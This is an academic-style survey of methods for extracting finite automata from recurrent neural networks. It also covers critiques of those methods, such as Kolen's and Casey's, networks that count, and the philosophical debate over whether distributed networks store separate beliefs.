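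A network can also use information about the path that led to a node. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained a 15-unit network on 21 of the 43 grammatical strings with three to eight letters. After TSSXXV, it gave P an activity of 0.54 and V 0.48. After TSSSXXV, which has one more S, the activities were 0.02 and 0.97, because only a second V could end the string within eight letters. On the 22 strings left out of training, the network made 165 predictions. It predicted an impossible letter in 10 of them and missed a possible one in another 10. An ordinary automaton would need extra states to track length, while the network used small differences between hidden states at the same node. The researchers therefore called it a "graded state machine".

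The network was much worse at preserving information that had no immediate use. In one task, the last letter of a sequence depended on the first, and the section in between was the same for both possible first letters. After 2.4 million letters of training, a 15-unit network still predicted both possible endings regardless of the first letter. An automaton handles this with two copies of the middle section, one for each first letter. When the researchers made the first letter slightly change the probabilities in the middle section, the network predicted the right ending 66.9% of the time, predicted the wrong one 11.3% of the time and made no clear prediction in the rest.

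### Second-order networks

Cleeremans and colleagues compared the clusters with a grammar they already knew. In *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992) extracted complete automata, including the transitions between states. In *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, Watrous and Kuhn (1991) demonstrated a separate extraction method for the same kind of network.

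A second-order network multiplies hidden activities by inputs:

h_i(t+1) = s(Σ_j,k W_ijk h_j(t) x_k(t))

Here h_j is the activity of hidden unit j, x_k is the input unit for symbol k, and s is the logistic function. Only one input unit is on at a time, so each symbol in effect has its own matrix of weights from the old hidden state to the new one, much as an automaton's transition table has a separate column for each symbol. In Elman's network, however, a symbol only adds a fixed amount to each hidden unit's total input.

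One hidden unit also served as the output. The network received feedback only at the end of each string, when this unit had to be on if the string belonged to the language and off otherwise.

The usual test cases were the seven Tomita languages. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, define them with the symbols a and b:

| Language | Strings it contains | States needed |
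|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only a's | 1 |
| 2 | Repetitions of ab | 2 |
| 3 | An odd number of a's must be followed by an even number of b's | 4 |
| 4 | No three a's in a row | 3 |
| 5 | An even number of a's and an even number of b's | 4 |
| 6 | The numbers of a's and b's leave the same remainder when divided by 3 | 3 |
| 7 | b's, then a's, then b's, then a's, where any of these may be missing | 4 |

These counts leave out the state that an automaton enters once a string can no longer belong to the language. Giles and colleagues included it, so their automaton for language 4 has four states.

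### Extraction by quantization

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the extraction algorithm in detail:

1. Divide the range of each hidden unit, from 0 to 1, into q equal intervals. With N hidden units this gives q^N regions.
2. Make the region that contains the initial hidden state the start state of the automaton.
3. Run the network for one step from that hidden state with each possible symbol. If the result lies in a new region, add a state. If it lies in a known region, add only a transition.
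4. Repeat this for each new state in order of discovery, using the first hidden state that reached the region.
5. Stop when every state has a transition for every symbol. A state is accepting if the output unit was above 0.5.
6. Minimize the automaton with a standard algorithm, which merges states that no continuation could tell apart.

Eight hidden units and three intervals give 6,561 regions, but the search usually reaches only a small share of them.

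The algorithm works for any network that updates its hidden state in steps, so an ordinary SRN with two hidden units can serve as an example. The network is meant to detect an odd number of 1s:

h₁(t) = s(4[h₁(t−1) − h₂(t−1)] + 4x(t) − 2)

h₂(t) = s(4[h₁(t−1) − h₂(t−1)] + 4x(t) − 6)

Both units start at 0, and the network answers "odd" if h₁ exceeds h₂ by more than 0.5. With q = 2, each unit is either low or high, so there are four regions. The search reaches three:

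| Region | First hidden state | After 0 | After 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (low, low) | (0.00, 0.00) | (0.12, 0.00), in A | (0.88, 0.12), in B | Even |
| B (high, low) | (0.88, 0.12) | (0.74, 0.05), in B | (0.99, 0.74), in C | Odd |
| C (high, high) | (0.99, 0.74) | (0.27, 0.01), in A | (0.95, 0.27), in B | Even |

A and C give the same answer and lead to the same regions, so minimization merges them, producing the two-state automaton from the beginning of this section. The network had represented "even" with two regions, A and C, and entered C only when a 1 had just completed a pair. Minimization removes such distinctions, which resemble those in the 15-unit Reber network, and so loses some information about how the network works.

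This automaton is correct for strings of any length, but the network is not. After a single 1, h₁ exceeds h₂ by 0.76. Further 0s should not affect the output, but the difference shrinks to 0.69, then 0.64, and eventually 0.49 after eight 0s, so the network outputs "even". The extraction does not detect this drift because it follows the first hidden state in B for only one step. That step ends in B again, so the algorithm records a loop.

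### Automata that outperformed their networks

In Giles, Miller and colleagues' *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, a program generated a random ten-state automaton, which the researchers did not look at. They trained networks with six or ten hidden units on 1,000 strings, and three of the four training runs succeeded. The researchers extracted the same ten-state automaton from networks of both sizes, and at three values of the quantization level q in the smaller one. They chose it as their guess, and it was correct. The networks usually misclassified less than 1% of the 65,535 test strings, while the extracted automaton made no errors.

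The other values of q gave different automata, usually with more than 100 states. Researchers therefore needed a way to choose among them. Omlin and Giles increased q from 2 and took the first automaton that classified every training string correctly, which was also the smallest. They tested this rule on another random ten-state language, training 25 networks with eight hidden units on each set of strings. These are the average error rates on random strings of 1,000 symbols:

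| Training strings | Network | Smallest consistent automaton | Other consistent automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 700 | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |

In a second 1996 paper, *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles attributed errors on long strings to unstable internal states. The two-unit network above shows how such errors can develop and how an automaton can avoid them by treating all hidden states in a region as the same state.

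However, much of the improvement came from choosing the smallest automaton, not just from replacing hidden states with discrete ones. The other automata were discrete too, and on these long strings they made almost as many errors as the networks. Choosing the smallest works well when the correct automaton is known to be small. A finer division into regions can also turn some of a network's drift into additional states. The larger automata, though less accurate, may therefore have been more faithful to the networks, but Omlin and Giles did not measure fidelity.

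The error rates limit how closely the smallest automata can have matched the networks. With 1,000 training strings, the networks were wrong 4.59% of the time and the automata 0.02%, so they must have disagreed on at least 4.57% of the strings. The automata must have reproduced fewer than one in 200 of the networks' mistakes, a much smaller share than the M-of-N rules or TREPAN's trees did. In Zhou's terms, this is rule extraction using a network, with the aim of recovering the language.

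Such an automaton can still help explain why a network trained on short strings correctly classifies most strings of 1,000 symbols, since the information the network has to retain does not grow with the length of the string. Explaining the errors as well would require an account of the drift. For the two-unit network, that account predicts mistakes when a long run of 0s follows an odd number of 1s. Omlin and Giles reported how often their networks failed, but not which strings caused the failures.

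Extraction also assumes that a finite automaton is the right way to describe the network. John Kolen objected that the extracted states can depend on how the observer divides up the hidden states, and Blair and Pollack pointed out in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* (1995) that second-order networks can learn languages that no finite automaton recognizes. Other researchers built discrete states into the network instead of extracting them after training. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth replaced the logistic function with a step function when the network classified strings, and Das and Mozer's networks learned to sort their hidden states into clusters during training.

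### An automaton for a school reader

Natural language has no correct small automaton to recover. *Knowledge Extraction and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Schellhammer, Diederich and colleagues, 1998) describes an Elman network trained on 106 sentences from a primary-school reader, with each word replaced by one of ten categories, such as noun, verb or end of sentence. The network had nine hidden units and correctly predicted 69% of the next categories in the training text.

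The researchers sorted the 642 hidden states into k clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and moves the centres until they settle. Each cluster became a state of the automaton. If the same category led from one cluster to several others, they kept only the most frequent transition, and they chose the predicted category the same way. For combinations of state and category that never occurred in the text, the automaton jumped to a "rescue" state and predicted a noun.

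| Model | Correct predictions on the training text |
|---|---|
| Network with nine hidden units | 69% |
| Automaton with 8 states | 54% |
| Automaton with 18 states | 60% |
| Prediction from the previous category | 48% |
| Prediction from the previous two categories | 62% |
| Prediction from the previous three categories | 72% |

The eight-state automaton is readable and shows some sensitivity to position. Three of its states follow nouns, and the average positions of those nouns in the sentence are 3.1, 5.7 and 6.5. But the extraction lost whatever the network had gained from its longer memory. Even the 18-state automaton did slightly worse than a table based on the previous two categories, and it needed 62 transitions, compared with the table's 42 rules.

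Omlin and Giles's automata were more accurate than their networks because the simplification removed errors, whereas here it removed useful information. All these scores come from the training text, so they do not measure how well the network or the automaton would handle new sentences.

### Later algorithms

Jacobsson's 2005 review, *Rule extraction from recurrent neural networks*, classified the methods developed by then. Jacobsson also developed an algorithm called CrySSMEx, which divides the hidden states according to their outputs and transitions rather than by an even grid set in advance. It starts with a single automaton state that contains every observed hidden state. It splits a state if the hidden states in it lead to different outputs, or to different next states after the same input. It then merges states that the observed behaviour does not distinguish, and repeats both steps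 until every transition is certain.

Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, applied the algorithm to a network with 1,000 recurrent units that predicted the next word in sentences with relative clauses. The first split gave five states, one for each type of word the network predicted. This machine could not match verbs to their subjects. After "that", for example, it moved to a singular-verb or plural-verb state with fixed probabilities. The next version had seven states, including two for predicting nouns and two for predicting "that". The connections among the recurrent units were random and untrained, so training shaped only how later layers used the hidden states. An extracted machine can therefore describe a trained network well even if training did not create the differences between the network's hidden states.

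In 2018 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav adapted Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, which learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a string belongs to the language, and the network's output answers it directly. The algorithm assigns two prefixes to the same state if these answers agree for every continuation tried so far. An equivalence query is a request to confirm that a proposed automaton is completely correct or to supply a string that it gets wrong.

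No one can check every string, so the method needs a substitute for equivalence queries. Weiss (2021) describes the method as L* combined with iterative quantization. It compares the proposed automaton with one based on a coarse division of the hidden states. When the two disagree, the network's outputs determine whether to correct the proposal or refine the division. Like TREPAN, the method can query the network on any input, but it also uses the hidden states to look for mistakes. According to Merrill and Tsilivis, it recovered correct automata for all seven Tomita languages, though equivalence queries can require a lot of computation.

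Merrill and Tsilivis's method needs only a fixed set of strings. It first builds a tree with one state for each prefix of these strings, so a and ab have separate states. It then merges two states if the network gives the same answer for both and their hidden vectors point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine above 0.99. Merging can create loops, which let the automaton classify strings that were not in the tree. Finally, the method minimizes the automaton in the usual way.

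Merrill and Tsilivis trained networks with 100 hidden units on the Tomita languages and used 300 ten-symbol strings for each extraction. Their method recovered the correct automaton for languages 1 to 6 in every run. For language 7, it did so in three of five runs, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. A k-means method based on Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, also succeeded on the first six languages but reached only 57% accuracy on the seventh. The extracted automaton depends heavily on the threshold for merging states. When Merrill and Tsilivis lowered the required cosine similarity to 0.5 for language 2, the automaton accepted only the empty string.

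They also found extraction became easier when training continued after a network had reached perfect accuracy. For language 6, networks trained for 2 and 20 epochs scored the same, but correct extraction from the longer-trained one required far fewer strings. The number of states before minimization also tended to fall with further training, which suggests the network gave more similar hidden states to strings that belong together.

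Merrill and Tsilivis speculate that growing weights push the hidden units towards their extreme values, so the network behaves more like an automaton. In the two-unit network, for example, multiplying all the weights and biases by 2.5 keeps the difference between the units after a single 1 at about 0.99 however many 0s follow, so the network no longer loses the information that it has read a 1.

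## When the extracted automaton misdescribes the network

An extraction algorithm will return a finite automaton whether or not the network works like one. Kolen made this objection in *Fool's Gold* (1993). Two states of an automaton are equivalent only if every further input sequence produces the same output from both, but extraction by clusters or grids treats hidden states as equivalent when they lie close together. Kolen argued that these criteria can give different results because small differences between hidden states can grow, and because the type of machine an observer finds can depend on how the observer divides up the states.

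### Small differences that grow

Kolen's first example was a network with three recurrent units and no input. Its output was A when the first unit's activity was below zero, and B otherwise. He started the network from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. At the seventh step, some points gave A and others gave B. Within 50 steps, the points had spread over the whole attractor, the set of states that the network's activity stays within. The ball therefore did not correspond to a single automaton state, and starting from a smaller ball would only have delayed the spread.

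A simpler system shows the same effect. It doubles a number x between 0 and 1 and drops any whole-number part, so 0.8 becomes 0.6. Kolen divided the range into thirds:

| Region | Range of x | Range after one step | Possible next regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 1/3 | 0 to 2/3 | A or B |
| B | 1/3 to 2/3 | 2/3 to 1, and 0 to 1/3 | C or A |
| C | 2/3 to 1 | 1/3 to 1 | B or C |

Although each x has only one successor, points in the same region can move to either of two regions. Smaller regions don't solve the problem, because every step doubles the distance between neighbouring points. An interval 1/1,000 wide covers the entire range after ten steps.

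The quantization algorithm described earlier would hide this ambiguity, because it follows only the first point it finds in each region. If it starts at 0.2, it goes to 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, and records transitions from A to B, B to C and C to B. The resulting automaton produces A, B, C, B, C, B, C and so on. But the system returns from 0.6 to 0.2, so the real sequence is A, B, C, B, repeated. The automaton is wrong at the fifth step and at every fourth step after that.

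These examples show what a recurrent system can do, but they don't establish what training usually produces. The problem arises only if differences between hidden states grow. In a network that shrinks them, nearby states stay close.

### The choice of regions

For his second argument, Kolen imagined a point moving around a circle at constant speed. An observer checks the point at regular intervals and writes "r" if it is in the right half and "l" if it is in the left. The observer writes rrrlll if a full turn takes six checks, and rrrllll or rrrrlll if it takes seven. In any turn, the numbers of r's and l's differ by at most one.

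Kolen then collected the turns of many such points moving at different speeds. No finite automaton can recognize the resulting language, because it would have to compare two runs of unlimited length. The language is context-free, so an automaton with a stack can recognize it by adding an item to the stack for each r and removing one for each l.

If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the turns consist of r's, c's and l's in nearly equal numbers. One stack is no longer enough, because comparing the r's with the c's empties it before the l's arrive. The language is now context-sensitive, which is a more complex class, although the points move as they did before.

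This argument depends on pooling points with different speeds. A single point at a fixed speed produces at most three different turns with two regions and seven with three, and a finite automaton can recognize any finite list of turns. The example therefore doesn't show that a researcher could change the class of one trained network by moving a boundary. A network that accepts or rejects strings also has an output unit, which divides the hidden states in a way the observer did not choose.

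### Networks with stable states

Casey (1996) proved in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* that a network performing a finite-state computation must organize its hidden states to mimic the states of the smallest automaton for that computation. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* explains that the theorem concerns robust computation. Each automaton state needs its own region of hidden states, with room for small errors. From every point in a region, each symbol must lead into the region for the correct next state.

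The two-unit network that detects an odd number of 1s can illustrate this condition. Its next hidden state depends only on the new symbol and the difference d = h₁ − h₂. With all weights and biases multiplied by 2.5, the network has two suitable regions:

| Region | After 0 | After 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even: d within 0.1 of 0 | d between 0.002 and 0.018 | d between 0.979 and 0.987 |
| Odd: d within 0.1 of 1 | d between 0.979 and 0.987 | d between 0.002 and 0.018 |

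Noise that changes d by up to 0.07 at every step never takes this network into the wrong region. With the original weights, no such regions exist, because a long run of 0s brings d to about 0.31 from any starting point. In *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Horne and colleagues traced how regions that at first act like automaton states gradually break down as a network receives the same symbol repeatedly.

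If a network meets Casey's condition, meaning that it performs a finite-state computation robustly, a sufficiently fine grid is certain to recover the automaton. This answers Kolen's first argument well, but only for such networks.

Casey also claimed to have proved that noisy networks can perform only finite-state computations. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, found a mistake in the proof. Casey had assumed that a bounded, closed space can contain only finitely many separate regions. But the range from 0 to 1 contains infinitely many separate intervals, such as 1/3 to 1/2, 1/5 to 1/4 and 1/7 to 1/6. Casey (1998), in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*, acknowledged the error and gave a new proof. Maass and Orponen proved a more general version of the result, which requires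 only that the network's probability of answering correctly exceed one half by some fixed margin.

The kind of noise also matters. Maass and Orponen showed that for every regular language, some network can recognize it perfectly if the noise never exceeds a certain size. Gaussian noise has no such limit and can occasionally move a hidden state a long way. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, proved that under Gaussian noise no recurrent network can reliably recognize even the set of strings that begin with 0.

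Their proof uses a probability c that the noise erases all trace of the previous state in a single step. After r further symbols, the first symbol can change the probability of acceptance by at most (1 − c)^r. If c is 0.01, this is less than 1% after 500 symbols. When the noise is small compared with the distance between regions, c may be too small for the effect ever to show up in practice, so this result does little to weaken Casey's as a guide to ordinary experiments.

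### Building in discrete states

Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, built discrete states into a network by treating each hidden state h as a noisy version of one of several "true" states c_i. Their network, DOLCE, replaces h with a weighted average:

ĥ = Σ_i p(i | h) · c_i

Here p(i | h) is the probability that h came from c_i. Suppose one unit has two equally likely true states, 0.1 and 0.9, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. An activity of 0.7 then becomes 0.89. As the training error falls, DOLCE assumes less noise. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the same activity becomes almost exactly 0.9.

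Das and Mozer tested DOLCE on 3,000 new strings for each Tomita language. It made fewer errors than a network without clustering, one clustered only after training, and one that forced each hidden unit to 0 or 1 during training, as Zeng, Goodman and Smyth's had.

The comparison shows that discrete states can improve generalization on tasks that suit them, but not that ordinary networks have such states. Kolen remarked that the states in Zeng and colleagues' network form clusters because of the step function, much as they do in a digital circuit. He accepted that extraction is harmless when the automaton is the goal and the engineer will discard the network, but he objected to using the automaton to explain the network.

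Training can also produce stable states without a clustering step. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) reports that adding noise to Elman networks during training produced compact clusters that matched automaton states, and that the networks returned to their original states after a small disturbance. But the architecture may limit what training can achieve. According to *Metric Automata Theory*, state-space models, a recent type of recurrent network, cannot robustly recognize the flip-flop language, which requires remembering the most recently stored bit.

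### Clusters before training

Untrained recurrent networks already have clusters, as Kolen also pointed out in other work, so clear clusters are not evidence that a network has learned automaton states.

Tiňo and colleagues measured how useful these untrained clusters are. They divided the hidden states of a 16-unit network into as many as 300 clusters and counted how often each symbol followed each cluster. The resulting "neural prediction machine" keeps the network's transitions and replaces only its output layer, so it avoids the false transitions that an extracted automaton may have.

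One of the two data sets recorded changes in the intensity of a chaotic laser, reduced to four symbols. The other came from a language with nested pairs, in which every 1 needs a matching 3 and every 2 a matching 4, as in 1243. Each model's score was the average of −log₄ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the symbol that came next. Perfect prediction scores 0, and giving each symbol an equal probability scores 1.

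| Model | Laser | Nested pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Markov model with contexts of variable length | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Clusters from the untrained network | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Clusters from the trained network | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Trained network's own outputs | 0.14 | 0.52 |

On the laser data, clusters from the untrained network predicted almost as well as the trained network. A researcher who examined only the clusters from the trained network could easily have concluded that training had produced structure that was there from the start. On the nested pairs, training made a much larger difference and brought the score close to the best possible value of 0.48. Tiňo and colleagues recommend comparing every trained network with both a Markov model and clusters from the same network before training.

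### Counting without discrete states

Some recurrent networks learn tasks that no finite automaton can perform. In the language aⁿbⁿ, every string consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, trained simple recurrent networks with two hidden units to predict the next symbol in a series of such strings. A network cannot predict when the a's will end, but after the first b it should predict the remaining b's and then the a that begins the next string.

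A single unit is enough to show how a network can count. Let its activity h change as follows:

After each a: h becomes s(−3h + 1.5)

After each b: h becomes s(−5.4h + 2.7)

Both rules leave h = 0.5 unchanged, so 0.5 is a fixed point of each. Near a fixed point, one step multiplies the distance from it by the slope of the rule, which is the self-weight times h(1 − h). Here the slope is −3/4 = −0.75 for a and −5.4/4 = −1.35 for b. Each a therefore brings h closer to 0.5 and each b pushes it away again at roughly the reciprocal rate. The minus signs mean that h also switches from one side of 0.5 to the other at every step. Starting from h = 0.90 gives these activities:

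| String | h after the last a | h after each b |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| aabb | 0.69 | 0.26, 0.78 |
| aaabbb | 0.36 | 0.68, 0.27, 0.77 |
| aaaabbbb | 0.60 | 0.36, 0.68, 0.28, 0.77 |

After the first a, h exceeds 0.73 only when the numbers of a's and b's are equal. An output unit with this threshold would correctly predict the start of the next string.

Quantization would misdescribe this system. If a researcher divides the range into ten equal intervals, the activities after two a's (0.69) and four a's (0.60) fall into the same interval. The algorithm therefore treats aaaa as aa, and its automaton predicts the start of a new string after aaaabb. The unit's activity at that point is 0.68, so the output unit would still predict another b. A finer grid would distinguish more numbers of a's, but any finite grid eventually puts two different numbers into the same interval.

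Wiles, Blair and Bodén describe in *Representation Beyond Finite States* a trained network that counts in this way with two hidden units. The a's bring its hidden state towards a fixed point at (0.44, 0.03). The first b moves the state close to another fixed point, at (0.05, 0.41), and further b's drive it away. The corresponding slopes, which are eigenvalues of the matrix of partial derivatives, are −0.775 and −1.36. Their product is 1.05, close to the 1 that exact counting would require in a linear system.

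This explanation also implies that moving the hidden state one contraction closer to the first fixed point, and to the other side of it, should make the network predict one more b.

The networks were trained on strings with up to 11 a's. Many also handled 12 and 13, and one handled up to 18. Another training method, which kept weight changes only if they improved the predictions, produced a network that counted to 49. Since a real network has limited precision, an automaton with about 100 states could describe its behaviour, which is consistent with the theorems about noise. But such an automaton would not explain why the network can handle longer strings than it was trained on, whereas matched rates of contraction and expansion do.

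The mechanism also explains why these networks were hard to train. In the one-unit example, a self-weight of −4 gives a slope of −1. The fixed point attracts on one side of this value and repels on the other. Counting far requires one weight on each side of the boundary, both close to it. Small changes during training can push a weight across, and Wiles and colleagues report that networks trained by backpropagation repeatedly reached the solution and then lost it.

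Related networks learned the context-sensitive language aⁿbⁿcⁿ. As the network reads the b's, it counts down the a's along one direction (slopes of −0.725 and −1.42) and builds up a second count along another, which it counts down as it reads the c's (−0.762 and −1.34). Rodriguez and Wiles (1997), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting*, extended the analysis to a simple palindrome language, in which the network must also track which symbols it is counting. Because the same mechanism handles languages from different classes, these results support Kolen's doubt that the classes of automata theory are the natural way to sort recurrent networks.

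### A test for finite-state behaviour

Blair and Pollack developed a test for whether a trained network behaves like a finite automaton. They first divided the hidden states into those the network accepts and those it rejects. They then split each region according to which region each symbol leads to, and repeated this with the new regions. If every symbol eventually takes each region into only one region, the process stops with an automaton that matches the network exactly. Otherwise the number of regions keeps growing.

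Since a computer can check only finitely many points, they ran the procedure on two grids, one finer than the other, and compared the largest automata. Similar sizes suggest finite-state behaviour, while rapid growth suggests that no finite automaton matches the network. They tested networks with two hidden units, trained on small sets of strings from the Tomita languages:

| Language | States on a 200 × 200 grid | States on a 500 × 500 grid |
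|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 |
| 3 | 272 | 808 |
| 4, when first learned | 2,052 | 7,248 |
| 4, after further training | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 |
| 6, when first learned | 7,123 | 39,200 |
| 6, after further training | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 264 | 806 |

The networks for languages 2, 3 and 7 still showed no finite-state behaviour after 10,000 passes through the training data. Small automata can correctly classify the training strings, which all came from regular languages, but those automata would not describe these networks. The result shows that success on the training strings is not enough to justify an extracted automaton. Blair and Pollack suggested that larger training sets might prevent this mismatch, so the result doesn't cast doubt on every extracted automaton.

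The change to finite-state behaviour can be sudden. For language 4, the network began to match an automaton between the 371st and 372nd passes, although its weights moved a total distance of only 0.004.

The network for language 5 had no obvious clusters, yet the test indicated an automaton with seven states. Clusters are thus neither necessary nor sufficient for finite-state behaviour. Even when the process doesn't stop, its early stages can give reliable partial descriptions. For language 2, those stages showed that the network rejects every string ending in 1 and accepts every repetition of 10.

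### More than one explanation

Omlin and Giles found that the extracted automaton can depend on the grid, even when the network behaves like an automaton. This ambiguity can be resolved for behaviour alone, because every regular language has exactly one smallest automaton, apart from the names of its states. No similar guarantee exists for explanations of what happens inside the network.

One way to limit the choice is to derive the expected geometry of the hidden states from the task. Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*, generated training sequences with hidden Markov models, which move at random between a few unobserved states and emit symbols. An ideal observer would assign each unobserved state a probability and update it after every symbol. With three states, the probabilities define a point in a triangle, and the points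 the observer can reach may form a fractal.

Shai and colleagues found this pattern in a linear projection of the transformer's hidden states. The generator had only three states, but a three-state automaton would have missed the distinctions that the network represented. They predicted the pattern before they looked at the network, so their choices had less room to shape the result than they would with an arbitrary grid. But they fitted the projection to the data, so comparisons with untrained networks matter here too.

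In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched exhaustively for explanations of small networks that computed logical functions such as "exactly one of X and Y". Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Different algorithms also passed the same causal tests, in which researchers change internal states and check the effect on the output. Such tests can rule out many explanations, but in these networks they left more than one.

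*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that, under fairly general assumptions, a sufficiently complicated mapping between a network's hidden states and an algorithm's variables can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, language models with random weights passed the causal test perfectly for an algorithm that chooses which of two names should complete a sentence, although the models could not do the task. Researchers can avoid such matches by allowing only simple mappings, such as linear ones, but then the test depends on the assumption that the network encodes the algorithm's variables in that form.

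## Whether these analyses decomposed the networks

Researchers who found different hidden states for nouns and verbs, or for singular and plural subjects, had found parts of a representation. To decompose a network in Bechtel and Richardson's sense, they also had to show which parts of the network carry out which steps of the task. Similarly, the hours on a clock's dial are parts of what the clock represents, but they don't correspond to individual gears in the mechanism that moves the hands.

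### Why networks were a hard case

*Discovering Complexity* covers interconnected networks in a separate chapter, after its chapters on direct localization, complex localization and integrated mechanisms. A connectionist network is easy to take apart, but its parts seem to explain very little. Every unit sums its inputs and passes the total through the same fixed function, which is not a recognizable step in pronouncing a word or judging an argument. In fermentation, by contrast, different enzymes carry out different reactions, each an intelligible step from sugar to alcohol. A network that reads aloud differs from one that predicts words mainly in how its units are connected, so the explanation seems to lie in the organization and not in what each unit does.

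To reclassify a network from an integrated system to a case of complex localization, researchers would need to name its intermediate operations and assign each to a unit, a group of units or a direction. They would also need to show that interfering with one part disrupts only that part's operation.

The symmetry network of 1986 meets this standard. Its two hidden units compare the halves of the input in opposite ways. Of the 64 possible inputs, 56 are asymmetrical, and each hidden unit detects 28 of them. Removing one unit should therefore make the network wrong on exactly those 28 inputs. Few of the period's larger networks allow such a precise prediction.

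### The argument about stored beliefs

The best-known philosophical argument that distributed networks lack separate parts concerns beliefs. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that everyday explanations of what people do in terms of their beliefs and desires assume "propositional modularity", the view that beliefs are functionally discrete states that have meanings and cause other beliefs and actions.

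In one of their examples, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying. According to everyday psychology, there is a fact about which belief he used, even if he has held both for years.

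Many older models of memory had this property. In a semantic network, where labelled nodes and links stand for propositions, a researcher can delete one proposition and leave the rest unchanged. It also makes sense to ask which propositions a particular search activated.

Ramsey and colleagues trained a feedforward network, Network A, on 16 propositions such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, whose activation had to exceed 0.9 for true propositions and stay below 0.1 for false ones. Each answer depended on many weights and hidden units, and each weight contributed to the answers for many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it made no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one proposition had played a part in its answer to another.

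Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network, Network B, on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the extra proposition. On this basis they also argued that the networks storing the information that dogs have fur had nothing relevant in common that connectionist theory could describe, whereas everyday psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural group, about whom one can generalize. They called such networks a "chaotically disjunctive set".

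Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if networks of this kind are correct models of human memory, then beliefs as everyday psychology understands them do not exist, a position known as eliminativism. They did not claim that the networks were correct models. They also conceded that a hidden but discrete encoding might exist, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to their critics to show that one was likely.

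### Operations without separate beliefs

The input codes that Ramsey and colleagues published suggest another way of dividing up the task. Eight input units encode the animal and eight encode the property. The following table gives the number of property units that are on for each property, with the correct answers from training:

| Property | Property units on | Dogs | Cats | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
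| Fur | 4 | True | True | |
| Paws | 4 | True | True | |
| Legs | 4 | True | | False |
| Fleas | 6 | True | True | False |
| Scales | 2 | False | | True |
| Fins | 2 | False | False | True |
| Gills | 2 | | False | True |
| Eggs (Network B only) | 3 | | | True |

One rule covers all 17 propositions. A proposition is true of dogs and cats and false of fish if four or more property units are on, and false of dogs and cats and true of fish if fewer are on. The rule is an accident of the coding and has nothing to do with animals, but a network could learn it.

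Two hidden units would be enough, one that turns on for dogs or cats when at least four property units are on, and another that turns on for fish when fewer than four are on. The output would be "true" if either hidden unit was on. If the second unit were removed, the network would misclassify every true proposition about fish, and its other answers would stay the same. This is complex localization, yet no part of the network stores "Fish have gills" separately from "Fish have fins".

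A network could also store the propositions separately, with one hidden unit for each of the ten true propositions in Network A's training set. Removing a unit would then delete one fact, as propositional modularity requires. But if each unit responded only to its own proposition, the network would answer "false" to "Cats have legs", which was not in the training set. Network A correctly answered "true" to that proposition and "false" to "Cats have scales", which was also new.

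Both answers follow from the rule about property units, but they would also follow if the network treated cats like dogs. Ramsey and colleagues printed some of Network A's weights and its hidden state for "Dogs have fur", but they did not report analyzing what its hidden units did. The two imaginary networks show that a network can lack separately stored propositions without being an integrated system. That lack rules out one way of dividing the network into parts, but other divisions may still work.

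### Clark's replies

The philosopher Andy Clark, in *Beyond Eliminativism*, replied that a good higher-level description may group mechanisms that differ physically. On his view, talk of beliefs can do this even if it does not pick out discrete states in each system's processing. Cluster analysis gave connectionists such a higher-level description. NETtalk's three networks had completely different weights, but their cluster trees had the same main branches.

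The NETtalk cluster analysis is a good answer to the claim that networks with different weights can have nothing relevant in common. It is a weaker defence of beliefs, because the clusters grouped letter-to-sound correspondences, not propositions.

It also does not answer the argument about storage. Ramsey and colleagues had already considered identifying the belief that dogs have fur with the hidden state that "Dogs have fur" produces. They objected that people hold beliefs for years without using them, whereas a network has only one hidden state at a time. Their critics then suggested that the stored belief was the network's disposition to enter that state. Dispositions last, but in Network A they all depend on the same weights, so Ramsey and colleagues could make no sense of one being active and another inactive while the network answered a question.

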